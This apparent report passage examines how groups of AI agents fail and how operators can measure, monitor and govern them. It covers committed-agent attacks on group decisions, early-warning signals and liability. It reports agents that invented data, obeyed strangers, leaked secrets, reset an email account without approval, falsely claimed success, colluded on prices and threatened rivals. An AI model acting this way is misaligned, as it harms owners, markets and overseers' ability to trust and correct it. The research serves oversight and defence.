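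However, visible reasons also raised the dismissal rate before the attack by 17 points, from 26 per cent without them to 43 per cent with them. During the attack, this defence lowered the rate by 6 points, from 47 to 41 per cent.

In a stricter experiment using the second alert, Magistrali and Shani copied each group after 15 normal rounds, then continued one copy with six committed agents and the other without any. In some groups, they replaced the honest agents' reasons with random words to check whether longer prompts alone had an effect.

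| Honest agents' reasons | Dismissals without attack | Dismissals under attack | Increase | Captures under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 56% | 70% | 14 points | 6 of 6 |
| Visible | 62% | 65% | 3 points | 6 of 6 |
| Random words | 37% | 51% | 14 points | 1 of 6 |

Real reasons made the groups less responsive to the attackers but also started them closer to capture. They reached capture in 17 rounds on average, compared with 20 when reasons were hidden. In a separate set of eight groups, visible reasons delayed capture, so the effect on timing is uncertain. An operator would have chosen visible reasons by measuring only the increase under attack, or random words by measuring only captures. Neither choice is clearly right, because this alert has no correct answer. A useful test of a defence should therefore measure both the normal rate and the rate under attack, on alerts where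 one answer is known to be wrong.

Visible reasons also made the forecasts worse. As the number of committed agents rose from one to six, dismissals stayed roughly level and below the forecasts. An equation that only counts dismissals cannot represent the effect of a good counterargument.

### Recovery after an attack

In another experiment, six committed agents stayed in the group for either 5 or 30 rounds before new honest agents with empty memories replaced them. Thirty rounds later, the dismissal rate for the second alert averaged 0.53 after both the short and the long attack, close to its starting level and within the forecast range. Individual groups varied more, with five of the eight in each condition ending within 0.05 of their own starting rate.

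How the attackers are removed may also matter. In a test with four groups per method, the groups whose attackers were replaced left the captured state within four rounds and did not return to it in the next 55 rounds. The four groups whose attackers were removed without replacement all left the captured state within nine rounds, but all were captured again between rounds 48 and 56. These samples are too small to rank the methods, but they show that an operator should keep watching a group after its average has returned to normal.

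These recoveries seem to conflict with *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, in which some groups stayed in their new state after the committed agents had left. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Alert sorting | Opinion lists |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope of the group's response | At most 0.904 in the fitted curve | Above 1 wherever a group can lock |
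| What agents know about their peers | The last five partners' choices | Everyone's current opinion |
| Memory | Five encounters | None |
| Reward for matching | Yes | No |
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Nine models, including Gemma 3 27B |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Task | Judge an alert from evidence | Support one of two opinions |

The slope, which is the change in the group's next dismissal rate per unit change in its current rate, explains how both results can be true. Suppose one group dismisses at a rate of 0.3 and an otherwise identical group at 0.9. If the slope never exceeds 0.904, the gap of 0.6 shrinks to at most 0.54 after one update and 0.22 after ten. Both groups end at the same rate, so there is only one resting state. Committed agents move that state while they are present, and it moves back when they leave. In the opinion experiments, the steepest slope equals the majority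 force β. Where β is above 1, groups that start on opposite sides may settle in different states.

The bound of 0.904 is five times the largest rise in the response curve between neighbouring counts, which is the rise from four remembered dismissals to five. Few decisions support that part of the curve, and the bound's 95 per cent uncertainty range runs from 0.783 to 1.021, so the evidence favours a single resting state but does not prove it. At the rate where the group normally settles, the estimated slope is only 0.47, which helps to explain the quick recovery.

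The reward for matching cannot explain the difference, because it should make the alert groups more likely to lock. A five-encounter memory does not prevent locking either. If agents always followed the majority of their last five partners, the slope at an even split would be about 1.9, and in the naming game, groups with the same length of memory can keep a convention. The short memory helps explain the speed of recovery, because agents have about two encounters per round, so new encounters replace all they remember of the attack in about two and a half rounds.

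The model is a more likely explanation, since Llama 3.1 8B groups could lock on only a few option pairs in the opinion experiments too. The task also matters, since Gemma 3 27B groups locked on one pair of opinions and recovered on another. But the second alert was borderline, and a weak bias should make locking easier.

Temperature could also contribute. When Magistrali and Shani recalculated their bound for a temperature of 0.2, it rose to 1.191. A bound above 1 allows a second resting state but does not guarantee one, and they did not run groups at that temperature. In the opinion experiments, the response curves of two larger models barely changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5.

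No experiment has yet changed these factors one at a time. Magistrali and Shani tried to extend their test to Qwen, Gemma and Phi models, but these almost always gave the same answer to a given alert, which left too little variation to measure a response curve. This set of alerts therefore cannot show whether those models resist social influence.

### Early-warning signals

An operator may also look for warning signs without modelling how agents respond. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which researchers call critical slowing down. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) links it to fold and Hopf bifurcations. At a fold bifurcation, a stable state merges with an unstable one and disappears, as the contrary state does in the opinion game when the bias becomes too large. At a Hopf bifurcation, a steady state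 gives way to oscillation.

Let x(t) be the difference between a group's dismissal rate in round t and its usual rate. A simple model is

x(t+1) = λx(t) + noise

The number λ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains one round later. If the noise has variance σ² and λ stays constant, the variance V of x satisfies V = λ²V + σ², so

V = σ² / (1 − λ²)

The variance is 1.33 times that of the noise when λ = 0.5 and 5.26 times when λ = 0.9. The correlation between successive values of x, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals λ. Rising variance and autocorrelation are therefore the standard warning signals. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the corresponding formulas for continuous time, in which the variance grows without limit as recovery slows to a stop.

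In theory, these signals can show that a population is close to tipping while vote counts still show a large majority. In the earlier example of 100 agents with β = 2 and h = 0.1 that have settled on A, suppose all agents choose at once in each round. λ reaches 1 at the tipping point. With no committed supporters of B, λ is 0.11 and support for A is 99 per cent. With 20, λ is 0.43 and support for A is 93 per cent. With 27, λ is 0.75 and support for A is still 86 per cent.

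Slower recovery and rising variance predict a shift only if the pressure builds gradually. If an attacker adds 40 committed agents at once, the group changes state without its recovery slowing first. A chance fluctuation can also push a group into another state while its recovery rate stays the same. Variance can rise for harmless reasons, such as a busier or more varied stream of alerts.

The operator also has to choose the right quantity to watch. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) explains that a system with many interacting variables can have a tipping point even if its variance and autocorrelation do not behave as the simple theory predicts. A group of agents has many such variables, including memories, files and messages. Even a statistically sound signal may come too late or be too unreliable to act on, as *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide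 actionable early warnings* (2026) reports for the collapse of honey bee colonies.

Two studies have tried these signals on language-model agents. Magistrali and Shani looked for changes in variance and autocorrelation over six-round windows in 84 runs, 18 of which ended in capture. The signals ranked a window shortly before capture above an ordinary one 58 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When false alarms were limited to at most 10 per cent of ordinary windows, the variance signal gave warning of only one of the 18 captures.

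This failure is unsurprising because the fitted model of these groups has no tipping point, so captures may be ordinary fluctuations that cross a threshold. Six rounds also provide very little data. If λ is 0.5, an estimate from six observations has a standard error of roughly 0.35, which is too large to distinguish 0.5 from 0.9 reliably. A hundred observations would reduce the standard error to about 0.09.

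Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, had more encouraging results in a simulated community where agents work, share resources and die if they run out. They used prompts to weaken a particular value in about half the agents, then estimated how many members a community could lose before it would tend to collapse. The more fragile communities had a higher autocorrelation in population size:

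| Value weakened | Estimated margin before collapse (agents) | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The order agrees with the theory, but the differences among the first three are small, and any population that changes slowly has an autocorrelation near 1. The study compared different communities and did not test whether a rise in autocorrelation within one community predicts its collapse. Early-warning signals have therefore not yet been shown to predict failures in agent populations.

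### Choosing a measurement

The right measurement depends on what the operator needs to decide. An operator can use a response curve to estimate the damage from a given number of compromised agents. To find out whether the damage would last, the operator can add committed agents to a test copy of the group and then remove them, similar to the up-and-down sweep in the opinion experiments.

The sweep should cover both directions of change, because one can be much easier than the other. In fully mixed groups of 10,000 simulated Llama agents, Passaro and colleagues found that the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the preferred word was 24 per cent, while the median share needed to overturn the other word was 0.2 per cent.

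| Measurement | Data needed | Decision it informs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size sweep | Repeated runs at several sizes, including the planned one | How many agents to deploy together | Conventions that an established group could keep, and the effects of a realistic network |
| Response curve | Logs of each agent's choices and what it had seen of its peers | How many compromised agents the group can tolerate, and which defence to use | Situations that are rare in normal operation, persuasive arguments, and differences in the number of contacts |
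| Up-and-down sweep of committed agents | A test copy of the group, with time to settle after each change | Whether removing attackers is enough or the group also needs a reset | Where attackers sit in the network, and slow recovery that looks like a lock |
| Error correlation | Each model's answers to the same questions, with known correct answers | Which models to combine, and how far to trust their vote | Rare questions on which every model fails, and errors that arise only through discussion |
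| Random-start test | Groups that start from widely different opinions, plus agents that answer again without peers | Whether to change the model and prompt or the contact between agents | Slow drift that looks like a built-in answer |
| Early-warning signals | A long, regular record of a well-chosen quantity | When to investigate or pause the group | Sudden attacks, chance jumps, and changes in a quantity that nobody records |

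## Who can run the measurements and act on them

An operator that owns every agent can keep the logs and make the test copies that group measurements require. A company whose agents deal with other companies' agents has only its own logs, and nobody can copy an open site along with all the agents that use it.

Reid and colleagues divide populations into three governance tiers, according to the least governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept the same rules, such as the terms of a marketplace. In open environments, agents meet without common rules, except standards some owners adopt voluntarily.

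| | One operator | Several organisations | Open population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | The operator can log every agent | Each organisation logs its own agents | Owners may log their own agents, but many agents have no verifiable identity |
| Authority to set rules | The operator | The shared agreement or the platform | Nobody |
| Means of stopping agents | The operator can stop them all | Each organisation can stop its own, and the platform can suspend any of them | Owners can stop their own, and a site can only exclude them |
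| Testing the group | A full copy in isolation | A joint test, or simulated partners | Simulated strangers |

The tier affects four practices. Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents and principals that caused it, and authorisation means ensuring that each agent has a mandate for what it does. Oversight means watching agents closely enough to intervene, and evaluation means testing whether the system is fit for its purpose.

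A company can leave the first tier without noticing, for example when a customer sends an agent to deal with the company's service agent. The group then includes an agent the company does not control.

### One operator

An operator that owns every agent has the authority to act, but may lack the time or the right records. If 100 agents each request six approvals an hour and each request takes a minute to review, the operator needs ten reviewers working without a break. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and slowing the agents down when requests exceed it. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests. If reviewers catch only 12 of 20 planted errors, the operator knows that approval offers limited protection.

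Even with complete logs, an investigator may be unable to find the step that caused the harm. The record may be too long to search effectively, and sometimes no single step was decisive because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Stopping the agents also takes preparation. If an operator shuts down an orchestrator, the agents it started may keep running unless the shutdown also reaches them or they have a time limit.

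An operator can see a mistake and still struggle to correct it. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, until a person ended the search.

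Testing before deployment could reveal such problems more cheaply. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, written for organisations that control all their agents, recommends testing in stages, with more potential for harm at each one. An insurer might start with simulated claims, then let the agents process real claims without paying any, and then allow small payments. At each stage, testers would compare evidence from simulations, records of real behaviour, simpler systems and deliberate attacks. No single method is reliable enough, so the case for moving to the next stage is strongest when several methods give similar results.

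The 2026 report adds tests in which the operator deliberately causes a fault, such as making one agent unavailable or giving two agents contradictory data, and checks whether the group contains or amplifies it. Even so, simulations are much simpler than real deployments. Many systems never get past the experimental phase because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. The usual way to win approval is to restrict what the agents can do, which also makes them less useful.

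### Several organisations or none in charge

When agents belong to different organisations, records may stop at the boundary between them. Each organisation can sign the log of its own agents' actions so that others can detect later changes. A signature shows that the organisation vouches for the log, but it does not prove that the log is true.

Mistakes also become harder to undo. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again at purchase would prevent the problem, and a cooling-off period would give the buyer time to reverse the purchase.

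Organisations may not want to find some failures. Sellers gain when their agents collude, so a marketplace cannot rely on them to report collusion. The marketplace can require sellers to monitor their agents, and it can itself look for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved. It can also require joint tests of different companies' agents. Without joint tests, a company can measure how its own agents respond to others, but has to guess how its partners' agents will respond.

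In an open population, no one can require owners to take part in tests or share records. If a failure spreads across several platforms, their operators would have to stop it together. Reid and colleagues found no forum where operators could coordinate this, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that halted other people's agents.

### What owners could see in a live test

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a live test of six agents with real tools. Each agent had a human owner, a separate virtual machine, long-term memory and access to a chat server. The agents also managed email accounts, and they could run programs and edit their own instructions. Four ran the model Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty invited researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

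The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, used resources without limit and passed unsafe practices to one another. The study shows that such failures can happen but does not estimate how often. The researchers also did not follow the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, which is not meant for several users who may not trust one another.

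In one case, a researcher gave someone else's agent a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. The agent later revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. The researcher then asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the email account. It asked the researcher to confirm, went ahead and reported success, but it had cut off its own access to email without reliably checking that the secret was gone.

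The researcher saw only the agent's report of success, and the owner lost the use of the agent's email without having approved the reset. Only someone who inspected the email system could have checked whether the secret was still there. In several other cases, agents also reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. An owner therefore needs a record that the agent does not write, especially when the agent can edit its own memory files.

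Different failures are visible to different people. A stranger who extracts private information from an agent knows about the leak, but the agent's owner may not. Whoever hosts an agent can see that it is using too much computing power. Someone can see an unsafe practice pass from one agent to another only with the records of both, which may belong to different owners.

The agents sometimes behaved safely. They referred suspicious emails to their owners, and some attacks failed. They also tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act independently. In the password case, the agent sensibly asked for confirmation before a drastic step, but it asked the stranger instead of its owner. Asking for approval protects an owner only if the agent can tell who has the authority to give it.

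### Making agents visible to other owners

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses three ways to make agents' activity easier to follow: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Suppose a shop receives an unusually large order. An identifier could show that an agent placed it, real-time monitoring could flag it before it goes through, and a log could help an investigator reconstruct what happened. Each measure can reveal more or less detail. For example, an identifier might also include the name of the person responsible for the agent.

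*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to support identifiers that show which developer is accountable, and to work with developers to understand how agents behave in use. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents are easier to monitor than human employees in one way, because developers can make them record their activities automatically. But agents work too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

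Parts of such a system now exist. According to Reid and colleagues, AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents, requires organisations to log the full chain of agents' actions. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let merchants and banks in Australia recognise purchases made by agents. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on agents that prioritises identity, authorisation and security. The European Union's AI Act provides for automatic event logs in systems it classes as high-risk, but separate logs do not show which other owners' agents took part.

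The technical standards for verifying an agent's identity are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. Websites once had a similar problem, which Let's Encrypt solved by issuing free certificates automatically. Agents that run for months would be harder to serve because they have to keep renewing their credentials. Current systems make credentials expire quickly because an issuer has no reliable way to tell everyone that it has withdrawn one.

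Incident sharing is also weak. Public databases mostly record harms that have already become public, and companies have little reason to report embarrassing failures they caught internally. These failures are often the most useful to other operators because they show which safeguards worked.

Chan and colleagues discuss two drawbacks of visibility, the loss of privacy and the concentration of power. A log of an agent's work may contain its user's messages, purchases and medical appointments. Sharing less information can help protect privacy. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. An agent could similarly prove that its user has enough money without revealing the balance.

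Shared records could also weaken competition. A log that rivals could read might help sellers keep prices high, as the public board did in Anthropic's pricing game. Letting only the marketplace read the log avoids this problem, but the marketplace could then study every seller's strategy, which is a problem if it also sells products.

Identifiers also give power to whoever issues them. If most sites accept credentials from only one issuer, that issuer can exclude an agent, or a competitor's whole product, by refusing to renew its credentials. Several issuers would limit this power, but a person could then collect identities from each and pose as many people unless the issuers compared their records.

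### What developers test before release

Developers often release a model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. According to Anderson, these cards contained very few tests of groups as of late August 2026. The only ones were Vending-Bench Arena, in which models run competing businesses, and some basic tests of multi-agent capability in the card for Claude Opus 5.

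Anthropic lists the Opus 5 tests of "multi-agent orchestration" under capabilities, alongside skills such as coding and long-document reasoning. A high score on the orchestration tests shows that a team of agents can finish its work, but not that it will stay within its instructions or stop when told to.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Vending-Bench Arena, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. In other simulated businesses, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also interacted with other agents much more, so it had more opportunities to collude.

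In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the card for those two models has a chapter on agentic safety, which covers influence campaigns and hostile instructions hidden in what agents read. Anthropic published its experiments on conflict and collusion in groups of agents separately from the cards, so someone who compares models by their cards could miss them.

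Developers could also publish how a model responds to different majorities on a few standard tasks, or how many agents stop when a working team receives a shutdown order. Customers could then start from these results when they test their own groups of agents.

### Where to act

People who agree that groups of agents can fail still disagree about where to intervene. A commenter on the forum post *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* argues that developers need to align individual models before studying groups, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face each cared more about their goal than about avoiding harm. The commenter goes too far in claiming that no group dynamic was involved, since messages from peers overcame some agents' doubts. But better-behaved agents might never have used the message board to search for ways to cheat.

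Training can change how agents treat one another. Anderson reports that Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help the models resist hostile agents, and left that training and some business training out of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did not behave this way in that test, but it still formed cartels in a third of Andon Labs' other simulations.

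In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) agree that training safe models is essential but want equal investment in the environment that agents share. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that ignore the warning return with a catch. If nothing changes, fewer boats will turn back next time. Well-behaved agents could similarly lose out to others, and no developer can ensure that every agent in an open environment is well behaved.

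Fines could remove the advantage of ignoring the warning, but only if someone can detect violations. If a catch is worth 1,000 and the fine is 3,000, a boat with a one-in-four chance of detection expects to pay 750, so it still profits on average from ignoring the warning. If the chance rises to one in two, the expected fine is 1,500 and the boat does better to turn back. Agents without identifiers can avoid fines by returning under a new name.

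*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a detailed version of this approach, in which a "governance-graph" sets out norms, monitoring, rewards, sanctions and who enforces them. The aim is to give agents incentives to behave well while they are running, so that safety depends less on what they learned in training. This suits a marketplace better than an open population, because a marketplace has an owner who can enforce the rules. The Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (2026) presents an argument by Virgilio Almeida and colleagues for dividing authority among several independent bodies and keeping people involved. That would limit the power of any one body, but the bodies would have to coordinate in an emergency.

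A third approach is to make people or companies legally responsible and let them decide how to prevent harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that this can fail if the law tries to divide responsibility among individuals under four conditions:

- A participant is responsible only for outcomes to which it contributed.
- Its share of responsibility cannot exceed what it could have foreseen.
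- At least one participant has a substantial share for every type of outcome.
- The shares add up to the whole.

The conditions conflict when people and sufficiently autonomous AI agents influence one another in a loop. Suppose a doctor and an agent jointly decide who gets a ventilator, and each could foresee too little to bear more than 40 per cent of the responsibility for a death. Nobody would then bear the remaining 20 per cent. With four participants, the same limit would leave no gap, because each would need to bear only 25 per cent.

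The theorem's threshold is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of participants in the smallest such loop. An agent's autonomy is the product of two fractions: how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. If these are 0.8 and 0.7, the product is 0.56, which is above the threshold of 0.5 for a loop of two but below the threshold of 0.67 for a loop of three. The conflict arises only if even the least autonomous agent is above the threshold. When that agent is below it, Tibebu and Shemtaga construct ways to assign responsibility that meet all four conditions.

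The proof assumes that each agent's actions are a mix of those a human directs and those the agent chooses itself, and that the pattern of interaction stays fixed during the period studied. Tibebu and Shemtaga confirmed their predictions on 3,000 artificial groups, but those groups followed the same formal model, so the test does not show that real organisations fit it.

The theorem also holds the agents' autonomy fixed. More auditing alone cannot resolve the conflict, but an operator can bring the agents below the threshold by requiring approval for more actions. Alternatively, the law can drop one of the conditions. Courts already hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that cannot be divided among them, and Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest similar arrangements for groups of people and agents. A hospital could also accept responsibility in advance for whatever its agents do, including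 outcomes nobody there could foresee.

Such rules would give the hospital a strong reason to test its agents as a group. They would have less effect in an open population, where a victim may be unable to find out who owns the agents that caused the harm.
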